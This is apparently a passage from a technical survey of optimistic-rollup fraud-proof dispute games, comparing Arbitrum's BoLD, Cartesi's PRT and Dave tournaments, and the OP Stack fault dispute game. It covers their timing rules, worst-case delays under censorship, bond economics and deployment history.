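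History commitments and simultaneous matches would already finish a dispute within two challenge periods, as Alvarez and colleagues point out, so speed alone did not require a new design. BoLD keeps that limit, but it also lets one honest move answer many false claims and can add levels to a dispute without lengthening it by weeks.

### The graph of claims

The contract stores the dispute as a graph. Each node is a claim about one stretch of the computation and records where the stretch starts, how long it is, and two hashes. One hash, the base, commits to the states before the stretch. The other, the span, commits to the states within it.

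A root node covers the whole computation. A nonterminal node covers more than one step, and bisecting it adds two child nodes, one for each half. A terminal node covers a single step. Its only possible child is a proof node, which the contract adds when someone submits a valid one-step proof.

Two nodes are rivals if they cover the same stretch and have the same base but different spans. Suppose two four-step claims agree on S1 and S2 and differ from S3 onward. Their roots are rivals, and so are their second halves. Their first halves are identical, so the contract stores that half once and links both roots to it. If the claims had differed from S2 onward, their first halves would be rivals but their second halves would not, because the bases would differ. Bisecting two rivals always produces exactly one pair of rival halves, and following those pairs down leads to the first step on which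 the claims disagree.

| Move | When the contract accepts it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Post a claim | With a bond, if nobody has posted the same claim | Adds a root |
| Bisect | The node has a rival and no children | Adds two halves, or links to existing ones |
| Prove a step | The single-step node has a rival and the proof is valid | Adds a proof node |

Nobody has to wait for a turn before making a valid move.

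### How the timers decide

Each node has a local timer, which starts when the node enters the graph and stops permanently when a rival appears. If a rival is already there, the timer stays at zero. The contract treats time without a rival as evidence that nobody can refute the node, or that nobody needs to. A proof node's timer is infinite from the start.

The contract combines the timers from the bottom up. A node's total is its own local timer plus the smaller of its two children's totals. The contract uses the smaller total because a claim about a stretch is true only if both halves are true. A root's total is therefore the smallest sum of local timers along any path from the root to a node without children.

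The contract confirms the first root whose total reaches a threshold T of roughly one challenge period. If two roots reached it in the same round, the contract would confirm neither, but the theorem below rules this out when its assumptions hold.

The defender posts the true claim and watches every path down from it. If a path's sum is below T and its last node has a rival, the defender bisects that node or, if it covers a single step, proves it. Otherwise the defender waits. It never has to examine the rest of the attacker's claim or work out where the attacker's later states came from.

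### A dispute with two false claims

Take a four-step computation with a threshold of seven days. The attacker can censor for six days in total. To keep the numbers simple, honest moves take no time when the attacker isn't censoring. The three claims are:

- A, the true claim: S1, S2, S3, S4
- B, false from the third step: S1, S2, X3, X4
- C, false from the second step: S1, Y2, Y3, Y4

On day 0 the defender posts A. On day 2 the attacker posts B, bisects it and starts censoring. A's timer stops at two days. The defender tries to bisect A, but the censorship delays the move until day 5. Until then, neither half of B has a rival, so both of their timers run.

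When the defender's bisection arrives, A's first half is a node the attacker has already created for B, with three days on its timer. Those days now count for A too. A's second half is new, and it stops the timer on X3–X4. The defender immediately bisects S3–S4 into two single steps, neither of which has a rival.

On day 6 the attacker posts C and bisects it twice, down to its first two steps. This stops the timer on S1–S2. The defender bisects S1–S2 and proves the step to S2, which the attacker disputes. The attacker then gives up.

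The table shows each timer in days and omits those that never leave zero.

| Timer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| S1–S2 (A and B) | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| X3–X4 (B) | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| S3, and likewise S4 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
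| S1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Proof of S2 | – | – | – | – | – | – | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Y3–Y4 (C) | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total for A** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| **Total for B** | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total for C** | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On day 10, the path from A to S3 totals 2 + 0 + 5 = 7 days, and so does the path to S4. The path to S1 totals 10 days, and the total for the path to S2 is infinite. The smallest total is 7 days, so the contract confirms A.

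B stays at three days because its second half has a rival. Bisecting that half would only set X3 against S3, and the defender can prove the step to S3. C's second half has no rival, but that doesn't help C because its first half contains Y2 and stays at zero.

The dispute lasted ten days, seven for the threshold and three for the censorship, and C added no delay. If the attacker had posted C on day 7 instead, the path from A through S1–S2 would already have reached seven days, and the defender could have ignored C.

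### Why extra false claims add no time

Alvarez and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let C be the censorship budget and k the number of bisections needed to reach a single step. A path from a root then has at most k + 2 nodes, including the proof node. Without censorship, the chain executes a move within δ rounds of its submission.

The first half of the proof counts how much time the attacker can waste. Take any path down from the true root. In a round when its sum does not grow and is still below T, the path's last node has a rival, so the defender has already submitted a move that will lengthen the path. (At the very start, that move is the posting of the true claim itself.) One of three things must then be happening:

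- The chain executes the move. This can happen at most k + 2 times.
- The move is still within its normal waiting time, which is at most δ rounds for each of the k + 2 moves.
- The attacker is using up a round of its censorship budget, of which it has C.

At most C + D rounds are therefore wasted, where D = (δ + 1)(k + 2). After T + C + D rounds, every path from the true root has a sum of at least T.

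The second half shows that no false root can get there too. Starting from a false root and the true root, choosing the pair of rival halves at each bisection gives two paths whose nodes are rivals at every depth. At most one timer on these paths can run in any round. Two nodes at the same depth stop each other's timers as soon as both exist. A deeper node can exist only if someone has bisected a node above it, and the contract allows that only when the upper node has a rival, which has already stopped its timer.

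The two sums therefore cannot add up to more than the time that has passed. By round T + C + D, the true path's sum is at least T, so the false path's sum is at most C + D. The false path cannot end in a proof node, because nobody can prove its false step. So if T is greater than C + D, the contract confirms the true root and no other. Setting T just above C + D gives the limit of two challenge periods, 2(C + D), regardless of the number of false claims.

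The proof assumes a secure hash function, a sound system for one-step proofs, and a defender that posts its claim at the start. If a false claim has no rival for two days because nobody was watching, its timer gains two days, just as it would from two days of censorship.

### Two weeks, and when withdrawals actually take that long

Suppose a computation has 2^55 steps, an Ethereum block takes 12 seconds, and an honest move normally gets through within 25 blocks, or five minutes. D is then 26 × 57 = 1,482 blocks, about five hours. With a threshold of one week, the design tolerates about 6 days and 19 hours of censorship, and every dispute ends within 14 days. To tolerate a full week of censorship, the threshold has to be five hours longer, which raises the limit on a dispute's length to 14 days and 10 hours.

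A threshold that is too short puts funds at risk as well as the timetable, because a false claim can reach the threshold first if an attacker keeps the true claim off the chain for longer than T.

The first of the two periods is the rival-free time that the contract always requires, even for a claim that nobody disputes. The second is the time the attacker can waste, nearly all of it through censorship.

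An attacker can wait until the true claim is one hour short of confirmation and then post a rival, which stops the true claim's timer. If the attacker cannot censor, the defender bisects within minutes and the timers start running again on the halves. The attacker can interrupt them with further bisections, but each interruption lasts only until an honest move arrives, and the dispute still ends about five hours after the week is up. If the attacker instead censors for six days after its late challenge, people with withdrawals in that claim wait more than 13 days.

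An attacker who challenged on the first day and censored for the same six days would cause the same delay. The late challenge gives users less warning, since they learn they may have to wait another week when they expected their money within the hour. Either way, the attacker needs a rival in place while it censors, because if no path from the true claim ends in a rival, the timers keep running and the defender has no moves to block.

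Alvarez and colleagues give the duration as one to two weeks, depending on how much the attacker censors. This bound covers a single dispute. An attacker willing to lose more bonds can also dispute later claims, and the theorem does not limit the combined delay.

### Reading the timers without paying for every block

Updating every timer in every block would use far too much gas, so BoLD's contract stores only when each node entered the graph and when it first had a rival. It can calculate any local timer on request from those two times.

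The design adds an update move that makes the contract recalculate one node's stored total from its local timer and its children's stored totals. Once every path from the true root has reached T, the defender updates the deepest nodes first and works up to the root. A stored total can be out of date, but it never exceeds the real one, so an attacker cannot use updates to push a false root over the threshold.

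Each update also includes a target value, and the contract skips the work if the stored total is already that high, so duplicate updates use little gas. An auditor should check that the contract uses the target only for this comparison and always calculates the new total itself.

Without censorship, updates take at most (δ + 1)(k + 1) rounds. In the example above, that is nearly five hours, which the designer must add to both the threshold and the overall limit.

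### Three levels in the same two weeks

Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* calls BoLD's three levels block, bigstep and smallstep. All three belong to one graph. When two claims differ over a single coarse step, anyone can use a move called refinement to add a finer commitment beneath either version. Time from the upper levels still counts, so a path with five days at the block level needs only two more below it.

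The attacker can place false finer commitments under a true coarse step. If the contract still took the smallest timer total at that point, one false commitment with a stopped timer could hold back the true claim forever. The contract therefore switches to the largest total among the finer commitments, so that one good commitment is enough for the true claim to advance.

This does not make a false coarse step easier to confirm. Every finer commitment beneath it must end in the same false state, so each one is a rival of the true finer commitment on the other side. The argument about rival paths therefore applies to all of them, and none can accumulate more than C + D.

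For L levels, D becomes (δ + 1)(k + L + 1). With the same numbers as before, going from one level to three adds 52 blocks, or about ten minutes. The real increase may be larger, because δ also has to cover the defender's computing time, and a refinement requires hashing a whole new set of states. If the hashing took an hour, applying a one-hour δ to all 59 moves would make D about two and a half days. The proof only adds up the waiting time for each move, so a designer can avoid most of this increase by giving refinements a long allowance and ordinary bisections a short one.

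Taking the largest total also means that a false finer commitment can help the true claim win. Suppose the true claim is a few minutes short of the threshold when the dispute reaches a finer level. If the attacker's false commitment arrives first and has no rival for those few minutes, the true claim is confirmed. Alvarez and colleagues describe a fully automatic way to repay the right party without rerunning the computation outside the contract. The dispute continues after the winner is known, until the true commitments at each lower level reach the threshold themselves. That could take considerably longer, but only the repayments would have to wait.

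### What the defender has to do

In the single-level version, the defender makes at most k bisections, one proof and k + 1 updates for each false claim. For a computation of 2^55 steps, where k is 55, that is at most 112 moves. A hundred false claims would require up to 11,200.

Apart from the true root, the defender never bisects or proves more nodes than the attacker has bisected. If the attacker posts a hundred false claims and does nothing else, the defender answers all of them by bisecting the true root once, because its two halves have no rivals. If all hundred claims first go wrong at the same step, the defender follows one path down to that step and proves it.

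To force the defender to do a lot of work, the attacker must make false claims with different first errors and bisect them all the way down. These claims still share the upper part of the graph, but this saves the defender only about 10% of its bisections. For a hundred different errors, the defender makes at most 4,927 bisections instead of 5,500, so its work still grows almost in proportion to the attack.

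Honest parties may have to do all this work at once. Alvarez and colleagues consider computing costs small compared with gas, but the time to prepare the moves does not grow with the number of false claims.

The theorem assumes that a round can fit any number of moves, but Ethereum, like any real blockchain, has limited space. If the attacker fills that space with its own moves, honest moves take longer than δ, and the two-week limit no longer follows from the proof. The paper acknowledges this problem and mentions that it can be reduced, but does not explain how. For very large attacks, the guarantee that additional false claims cause no extra delay is therefore weaker than the theorem suggests.

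If a dispute has several levels and bonds are smaller at the lower ones, an attacker with a fixed budget can post more false commitments there. The size of the bonds therefore affects how much computing power the defender needs, as well as how much money.

### BoLD on Arbitrum since 2025

The first public description of BoLD, in August 2023, had more complicated timer rules than the April 2024 paper, so an auditor working from the earlier description would check different rules. BoLD went live on the test network Arbitrum Sepolia on December 11, 2024. The Block reported that a governance vote had approved its launch on Arbitrum One and Nova, and it launched on both on February 12, 2025.

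Arbitrum now offers BoLD to every chain built with its software, including chains that post their claims to another rollup instead of directly to Ethereum. On a chain that keeps its list of approved validators, as Nova did at launch, the two-week limit still depends on at least one listed validator being honest.

Arbitrum's *BOLD economics of disputes*, written before the launch, names the Security Council as the only body that could step in if Arbitrum One's listed validators colluded. BoLD lets outsiders contest a false result themselves, but the proof assumes that the rules in the dispute contracts stay fixed. Anyone who can upgrade or pause those contracts can override the result of a dispute, so an audit of the game should include those powers.

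Each chain also decides whether to destroy forfeited bonds or use them to refund gas, pay honest parties, or fund its treasury. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* mentions a 1% bounty for defenders and warns against automatically giving the honest side everything, because an attacker can post bonds on both the true claim and a false one. If the attacker then receives the whole forfeited bond, it has delayed withdrawals for little more than the cost of gas. With a 1% bounty, it loses 99% of the bond on the false claim.

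## Pairing claims in a tournament: Cartesi's PRT and Dave

BoLD ends a dispute within about two weeks by making the defender answer every false claim at once, so how much work the defender has to do in that time depends on the attacker's budget. Cartesi, a project for rollups that each run a single application, instead limits how many opponents a claim faces at a time, which makes disputes longer. Permissionless Refereed Tournaments (PRT), its 2022 design, is a knockout bracket. Dave, published in 2024, lets a claim lose many short matches before it is eliminated, which removes much of the delay that a bracket causes.

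### A bracket of claims

Nehab and Teixeira could use a knockout bracket because history commitments stop an attacker's accomplice from deliberately losing while defending the true claim. The contract pairs the rival claims, a bisection match decides each pair, and the winners advance to the next round. N claims need log2 N rounds, rounded up.

The defender plays one match per round while the attacker's claims eliminate each other. If the attacker doubles the number of false claims, it must post twice as many bonds, but the defender plays one more match.

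Nehab and Teixeira tested this with one honest player against 300 dishonest ones. The disputed program calculated electricity bills for 100 households and ran for about 10.2 billion instructions under Linux. The dishonest players tampered with the meter readings before or after the program checked the readings' signatures, or changed the final bill. The honest player won in 128 minutes with all 301 players on a 48-core machine. With a separate core for each player, it would have taken an estimated 72 minutes, or nine rounds of eight minutes. An ordinary server acted as the referee, so the test gives some indication of the honest player's workload but doesn't measure how long an attacker could stall on a blockchain.

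### Why a bracket can take months

A knockout eliminates a claim after one loss, so the clock for each match has to be long enough that censorship cannot explain a timeout. Let T_c be the censorship budget, one week, and T_m the time both sides together need for their moves in one match, about two hours. If two of the attacker's claims meet and both let their clocks run down, the match lasts 2T_c + T_m. The whole tournament can then take

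(2T_c + T_m) × log2 N,

with the logarithm rounded up. For 2^20 claims, roughly a million, that is 20 rounds of two weeks and two hours, or more than 40 weeks. As in Arbitrum's earlier protocol, most of the delay comes from starting fresh clocks for each match.

Cartesi's implementation roughly halves this delay. According to *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a 2025 forum post by Dave's designers, the contract matches a winner with its next opponent as soon as one is free, without waiting for the round to finish, and the winner no longer gets back the time it has used. At least half the clocks are running at any moment, so at least half of the remaining clock time runs out every week and two hours. The attacker can still sacrifice one claim in each match by letting its week run out while the opposing claim keeps a full clock. With a million claims, this lasts about 20 weeks.

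Levels multiply the delay because a match between coarse claims cannot end until the tournament between finer claims has produced a winner. Eight false claims at each of two levels can therefore take 16 weeks instead of four. A third level would raise the delay to 64 weeks if clocks start afresh at each level. *Fraud-proof system*, part of Cartesi's documentation, gives the possible delay for the two-level version as a "few months".

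Coutinho describes three ways a rollup using PRT can respond to this delay. It can raise the bond, which excludes people with little money. It can allow for less than a week of censorship, which makes theft easier, though he finds this acceptable for chains that hold little value. Or it can tolerate the delay.

### Dave's groups and demotions

A contract cannot distinguish a party that refuses to move from one that cannot get its transactions through. Dave addresses this by counting timeouts. If a claim overruns by eight hours once, the attacker may be censoring an honest defender. If it does so in 21 separate rounds, censorship could explain every overrun only by lasting a week in total, which is the longest the attacker can censor.

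| Symbol | Meaning | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|
| T_c | Censorship budget | 168 hours |
| T_m | Time both sides need for the moves of one match | 2 hours |
| T_g | Grace period, the extra time on each clock | 8 hours |
| T_r = T_m + 2T_g | Length of a round | 18 hours |
| K = T_c / T_g | Demotions that eliminate a claim | 21 |
| G | Claims in a group | 4 |

Each round goes as follows:

1. The contract sorts the surviving claims by their number of demotions, fewest first, and cuts the list into groups of G. A claim left on its own at the end wins its group without playing.
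2. Every claim plays all the others in its group at the same time. Each side's clock holds half of T_m plus T_g, which is nine hours.
3. A claim that wins all its matches keeps its demotion count. Every other claim in the group gets one more demotion, whether it lost one match or three.
4. The contract eliminates any claim that has reached K demotions.

All rounds have the same length. The dispute ends when a single claim survives and at least T_c has passed since it began.

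Play starts as soon as there are two rival claims, but the contract has to accept new claims for a week in case somebody is censoring the true one. An attacker could therefore enter new claims with no demotions after several days of play. *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* says in its discussion that a claim can enter with demotions in proportion to its lateness.

An auditor should also check the last permitted demotion. If exactly eight hours of censorship can force a timeout, a budget of exactly 168 hours is enough to force 21 timeouts and eliminate the true claim. Nehab and colleagues eliminate a claim when it reaches K demotions, but for a later variant they argue only that a claim with *more* than K demotions cannot be honest. In their forum post, they assume that the attacker can force no more than 20 timeouts. That holds if each timeout takes slightly more than T_g of censorship, or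 if the budget is slightly under a week. Otherwise the contract needs to allow one more demotion.

A claim that loses to a one-step proof is certainly false, so the contract could eliminate it immediately. Nehab and colleagues only demote it in their analysis, because eliminating it early would not shorten the worst case. An attacker who wants delay will stop moving before anyone can prove the false step.

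### A dispute between four claims

Nehab and colleagues illustrate the rules with four claims, groups of two, and elimination after three demotions. In the run below, A is the true claim and the attacker does not censor. When two false claims meet, the attacker decides which one loses.

| Round | Groups | Losers | Demotions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B, C–D | B, D | A 0, C 0, B 1, D 1 |
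| 2 | A–C, B–D | C, D | A 0, B 1, C 1, D 2 |
| 3 | A–B, C–D | B, D | A 0, C 1, B 2, D out |
| 4 | A–C, B alone | C | A 0, B 2, C 2 |
| 5 | A–B, C alone | B | A 0, C 2, B out |
| 6 | A–C | C | A 0, C out |

In round 3 the attacker could choose whether C or D won, and the choice mattered because C had one demotion and D had two. It let C win, which kept three claims in play and left C with only one demotion. If D had won, B, C and D would all have had two demotions, and the dispute would have ended in round 5.

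Censorship can add two more rounds. In rounds 6 and 7 the attacker censors A's defender, so C wins and A is demoted each time. Both claims now have two demotions, but the attacker has no budget left for a third timeout, so A wins in round 8. In general, using the full budget adds K − 1 rounds.

### Keeping the attacker out of the matchmaking

Dave is faster than a bracket because of its sorting step. Suppose the attacker could choose the pairings, again with groups of two. It would pair each claim it wants to keep with one it is willing to lose, and repeat those pairings for K rounds. Half of its claims would then be eliminated, but the other half would have no demotions, and the attacker could start again with those.

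With K = 21 and 18-hour rounds, each halving takes 15.75 days, so the 20 halvings needed for a million claims would take 315 days. Nehab and colleagues give a shorter time for each halving, T_c + T_r, for a total of about 155 days. Their time per halving seems too low, since 21 rounds take longer than T_c + T_r. With either figure, Dave would be no better than PRT.

When the contract sorts the claims, first-round winners face each other in the second round and half of them must take a demotion, so the attacker cannot keep a large reserve of fresh claims. The attacker has a meaningful choice only in mixed groups, where claims with different counts meet because the number of claims with each count does not always divide evenly by G. A round has at most K − 1 mixed groups, no matter how many claims there are.

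### How many rounds a dispute can take

Nehab and colleagues prove that N claims need at most

O(K + log_G N + √(K log_G N))

rounds. Their proof follows the number of claims at each demotion count.

If no group were mixed, one in every G claims would keep its demotion count each round and the rest would be demoted once. The number of claims with k demotions after j rounds would then be N times the binomial probability of losing exactly k of j rounds, where the chance of losing each round is (G − 1)/G. Mixed groups let the attacker hold back some extra claims, but at most 4k + 1 at count k, however large N is.

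The binomial part drops below one claim for every count under K within 4K + log_G N + 2√(K log_G N) rounds. For a million claims at the recommended setting, this limit is about 123 rounds, after which at most 861 claims remain.

To deal with these, the proof looks at the leader, the claim with the fewest demotions. If the attacker protects the leader, the claims just behind it lose ground quickly. If it lets the leader lose, the leader falls back towards the others. Either way, it takes only a limited number of rounds to reach a point where at most one claim has k or fewer demotions, then k + 1 or fewer, and so on. Going through all the counts up to K takes at most 9K rounds, which gives a total below

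13K + log_G N + 2√(K log_G N).

The constant 13 is probably far too pessimistic. To find the real worst case for smaller disputes, Nehab and colleagues wrote a program that tries every choice an attacker could make. To simplify the search, they also let the attacker decide the true claim's results. The search covered groups of 2, 3, 5 and 9, values of K from 9 to 12, and up to 4,096 claims. One strategy always did at least as well as any other. Under this strategy, the claim with fewer demotions wins each mixed group, unless that would end the dispute and the other result would not.

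They then calculated the effect of this strategy alone for much larger disputes with up to 2^52 claims, and fitted the formula to the results. The coefficient of K was at most 2.66, but this figure covers only one strategy and is not a proved limit. The table applies each estimate to 2^20 claims with K = 21 and G = 4.

| Basis | Rounds | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Proved bound | 312 | 234 |
| Fitted formula | 95 | 71 |
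| Best known strategy, full censorship | 67 | 50.25 |
| Best known strategy, no censorship | 47 | 35.25 |

The exhaustive search did not cover the recommended group size or the recommended K. The strategy was the best in every case it did cover, and there is no obvious reason for a better one to appear at K = 21, so 35 days is a reasonable planning figure. A designer who needs a guarantee can rely only on the 234-day figure.

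### The two hours for a match

Dave has only one level because the contract checks its large final step with a validity proof. T_m must therefore include the time the defender needs to produce that proof. The designers break down the two hours in the discussion of their forum post. Each match has ten dissections, five per player, and each dissection divides the disputed stretch by 16. They allow about an hour to get these moves and a final proof onto Ethereum, or 5.5 minutes per transaction, which they consider achievable even if 70% of block builders are censoring. The other hour is for generating the proof. Their benchmarks with RISC Zero, a system for proving that ordinary programs ran correctly, suggest that proving takes about 5,000 times as long as running. A step can therefore cover at most 3,600 / 5,000 = 0.72 seconds of computation.

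Ten dissections are enough for 2^40 steps, far more than a rollup needs if each step takes 0.72 seconds. A week of computation contains only 840,000 such steps, which five dissections would cover.

With groups of four, the defender never has to produce more than three proofs at a time, however much the attacker spends. In 2025, the designers estimated that one player's moves would use 450,000 gas, or about 0.05 ETH at their assumed gas price. They extrapolated these figures from PRT, without a complete implementation of Dave to measure.

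### The recommended setting and its delays

A longer grace period makes each round longer but reduces the number of demotions a claim can survive. Nehab and colleagues found that the best balance depends on the number of claims, which nobody knows when a dispute begins. For a million claims in groups of four, a grace period of 4.7 hours gives the shortest delay, 33.5 days. They recommend eight hours, which adds less than two days to the delay and gives the defender fewer rounds to pay for.

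Larger groups also shorten the dispute. With the grace period that gives the shortest dispute for each group size, a million claims take about 56 days in groups of two and 26 days in groups of eight. But in groups of eight, the defender would need enough computing power for seven matches at once.

The table uses groups of four and an eight-hour grace period. The last column assumes shorter rounds that Nehab and colleagues have proposed but not fully analysed.

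| Claims | Rounds without censorship | Days without censorship | Days with full censorship | Days without censorship, proposed shorter rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^4 = 16 | 29 | 21.75 | 36.75 | 12.08 |
| 2^8 = 256 | 36 | 27 | 42 | 15 |
| 2^16 = 65,536 | 44 | 33 | 48 | 18.33 |
| 2^20, about 1 million | 47 | 35.25 | 50.25 | 19.58 |
| 2^32, about 4.3 billion | 57 | 42.75 | 57.75 | 23.75 |

For the recommended setting, the original paper lists 67 rounds and 35.25 days, although 67 rounds of 18 hours take 50.25 days. Victor Shoup noticed a mismatch of this kind, and the designers confirmed that the round counts include the 20 rounds an attacker can add by censoring.

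The paper's summary that disputes take two to five weeks also needs qualifying, because a million claims take slightly more than five weeks without censorship and more than seven with it. The forum post gives three weeks for an attack costing a million ETH, or about 333,000 claims at the suggested bond of 3 ETH. That figure holds only with the proposed shorter rounds; with the standard ones, the dispute would take 33 to 35 days.

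The defender's costs stay low. Making a million false claims would cost the attacker 3 million ETH in bonds. The defender would play three matches in each of 47 rounds against them and spend about 7 ETH on gas.

### What a single silent claim can do

Dave handles huge attacks well but is slow against tiny ones. An attacker can post one false claim and then never make a move. Each timeout demotes the claim only once, so the defender has to win 21 rounds, which takes 15.75 days. In BoLD, without censorship, a single false claim adds only a few hours to the usual week.

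Shoup calculates a smaller extra delay of 1.75 days because he assumes the shorter rounds. He argues that even this delay may be worth more than 3 ETH to an attacker, and that the bond should be higher. An attacker who also censors for a week can win 20 rounds and extend the dispute to 41 rounds, which take almost 31 days at the standard length and about 17 at the shorter one.

A one-level PRT tournament would settle the same dispute in about a week. Nehab and colleagues acknowledge that PRT can be faster when there are very few false claims, and suggest running both games in parallel and accepting whichever result comes first.

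### Could the rounds be shorter?

A standard round is long enough for both players in a match to use their full grace period. The proposed variant shortens the round from T_m + 2T_g to T_m + T_g, or from 18 hours to 10.

Each claim would carry a running total of lost time, T_d, in place of a demotion count. During a match, the contract measures how long each side's turns last. After the round, it takes each claim's longest total from any one match, subtracts the hour needed for moves, and adds the remainder to T_d. It sorts claims by T_d and eliminates any whose T_d exceeds T_c.

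Matches no longer have to finish. If one is still open after ten hours, the players have wasted at least eight hours between them, and the contract charges each for its share. It charges an honest claim only for time in which the attacker censored its defender.

Nehab and colleagues conjecture that the worst case takes the same number of rounds as before, but they have neither a proof nor an exhaustive search for this variant. The problem is difficult partly because the attacker can now split the eight hours between two false claims in any way, which allows many more choices than in the standard game. If the conjecture is right, groups of two would take 34 days for a million claims, about as long as groups of four do now, and the defender would play only one match at a time.

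Dave's advantage over a simpler design may depend on this conjecture. A reader commenting on *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm* proposed keeping the bracket, with groups of 50 and one time budget for the whole tournament. Without censorship, a million claims would take four rounds and just over four weeks. The defender would play 196 matches, compared with 201 in Dave under full censorship.

One of Dave's designers called the reasoning sound but pointed out that 49 simultaneous matches could require about 50 graphics processors. The reader then gave each side more than 16 hours for its moves, so that hardware for three matches could work through all 49. This raised the total to 33.4 days, still slightly less than Dave's 35.25. With full censorship, the reader's scheme would take about 40 days and Dave about 50. The reader's scheme is supported by a short proof in a forum thread, but it deserves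 a proper analysis before anyone builds the more complicated game.

### What Cartesi has deployed

Cartesi has deployed PRT on Ethereum's main network, but only in an application that serves as a bug bounty. This is hard to see because "Dave" is the name of both the algorithm described above and Cartesi's dispute software as a whole. Coutinho was already using the name for an implementation of multi-level PRT in April 2024, seven months before the Dave paper appeared.

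Cartesi's *Introducing PRT Honeypot* (2025) announced the first deployment in June of that year. The application holds CTSI, Cartesi's token, and anyone who can defeat the dispute game may take it. No administrator could change the contracts.

Cartesi's *Honeypot is Dead, Long Live Honeypot* (2025) explains that this version froze permanently during one of the team's own tests. The team posted a false claim six days into a tournament, which left it with one day on its clock. The honest side made a move, waited for that day to run out, and tried to claim its win, but the contract rejected the attempt because it found no such match. The code checked whether a match existed by looking at a field that held one of the opponent's hashes and treating zero as "no match", and the false claim contained an all-zero hash.

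The application could handle only one dispute at a time, so nothing after that point could ever be settled. About $1,000 of the Cartesi Foundation's money is permanently locked there. The bug was in the code, not the algorithm, but it had the effect of an endless delay attack. An outsider could have caused the same failure for little more than the transaction fees, because that version did not require a bond. Tests of a dispute game should therefore include claims filled with zeros and other impossible values, and check that every expired clock leads to a result.

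A second version of Cartesi's PRT Honeypot went live on November 8, 2025. *Cartesi PRT Honeypot v2*, a page on the rollup-monitoring site L2BEAT, describes a three-level PRT tournament with a challenge period of about seven days and an entry bond of roughly 0.23 ETH. The controlling contract is called DaveConsensus, but the tournament's last level checks one machine instruction directly, whereas Dave would verify a proof covering many. Only a Cartesi wallet can withdraw the funds in normal operation, so a long delay would inconvenience nobody else. The deployment therefore tests whether false claims can win but gives little indication of what attackers would do if thousands of users were waiting for withdrawals.

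At the end of 2025, Cartesi wrote that the Dave algorithm had moved "beyond research". The second honeypot was still running PRT in early 2026, with a prize of 50,000 CTSI according to Cartesi (2026). PRT version 2.1.1, announced that spring, fixed how the contracts refund bonds (Cartesi, 2026).

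## Charging a bond for every move: the OP Stack fault dispute game

In BoLD and Cartesi's tournaments, each claim commits to the whole computation, which stops accomplices from losing on purpose. The OP Stack, the software behind Optimism's OP Mainnet and several other rollups, has each claim commit to a single state, but it lets anyone answer any claim, and rival answers can exist side by side. An accomplice who gives a bad answer therefore loses a bond without displacing the honest answer. But every move needs a bond, and the defender usually has to lock up slightly more than the attacker for each false claim it answers.

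### A tree of answers

Every proposed state starts a separate game. The proposal sits at depth 0 of a tree, and each answer goes one depth below the claim it disputes. Base, a rollup that used this game until May 2026, describes two kinds of answer in its specification. An attack rejects the claimed state and gives a state halfway through the stretch leading up to it. A defence accepts the claimed state, places the error later, and gives a state halfway through the stretch that follows. Both count against the claim they answer.

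In the sixteen-step dispute from the first section, the attacker's states are correct up to S10 and false from S11 onward. The game goes like this:

| Depth | Posted by | Move | State | Outcome | Bond goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attacker | Proposal | False S16 | Fails | Defender |
| 1 | Defender | Attack | True S8 | Stands | Defender (refund) |
| 2 | Attacker | Defence | False S12 | Fails | Defender |
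| 3 | Defender | Attack | True S10 | Stands | Defender (refund) |
| 4 | Attacker | Defence | False S11 | Fails | Defender |

Depth 4 is the bottom of this small tree, so the defender answers the false S11 with a one-step proof. The contract executes the eleventh step from S10 and gets a different result.

The contract then resolves the claims from the bottom up. A claim fails if any of its direct answers stands. The proof defeats S11, which leaves S10 with no successful answer. S10 therefore stands and defeats S12, so S8 stands and defeats the proposal.

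If an accomplice had also attacked the proposal with a false S8 and let the attacker refute it, the proposal would still have failed, because the true S8 would stand. If the accomplice had posted the true S8 first, the contract would have rejected the defender's identical copy, but the defender could have protected the accomplice's claim by answering everything posted against it.

Optimism's *Fault proofs reference* gives the full tree a maximum depth of 73, with a split at depth 30. Claims down to the split are about the rollup's state at different points in its history, while those below it are about the state of a simulated computer partway through processing a single block. The lower part of the tree has room for 2^42 instructions, or about 4.4 trillion, and a one-step proof at the bottom checks one of them. The defender can get the upper states from an ordinary rollup node and run the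 slow simulation only for the disputed block, which avoids most of the hashing that history commitments require.

### Four clock rules and the stalling they prevent

Each side has 3.5 days in total along any path down the tree. A claim records how much time its side has used, and that side's next claim, two depths lower, continues from that figure, which Base calls inheriting the grandparent's clock. New branches inherit time too, so opening one does not reset the clock.

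Because clocks are inherited, the defender sometimes has to move on a clock that the attacker has already run down. After each move, the contract therefore checks how much time the mover's side has left for its next turn and adds more if necessary.

| Rule | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| 3.5 days per side, inherited down each path | Answering every move at the last moment |
| At least 3 hours left for the next turn | Leaving the defender a nearly empty clock |
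| At least 6 hours after a move at depth 29 | Reaching the split before the defender has had time to run the simulation |
| At least 27 hours after a move at depth 72 | Forcing a data upload that takes a day to clear |

The last rule concerns instructions that read outside data. The contract has only a hash of this data, so a player must upload the data before the one-step proof. If the data is too large for one Ethereum transaction, the player uploads it in pieces and then waits 24 hours in case somebody challenges the upload.

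The longest game follows from these rules. Both sides first use up their 3.5 days, or 84 hours each. After that, every turn lasts only as long as the extension that the same side received with its previous move. Moves at depths 1 to 72 can each bring one extension that somebody later uses: 70 of 3 hours, one of 6 and one of 27. The total is

2 × 84 + 70 × 3 + 6 + 27 = 411 hours,

or 17 days and 3 hours. L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet* gives the same figure for the extensions alone, 10 days and 3 hours. If the defender answers every move within minutes, a single fight to full depth lasts at most about 11 days and 15 hours, because only the attacker uses extensions.

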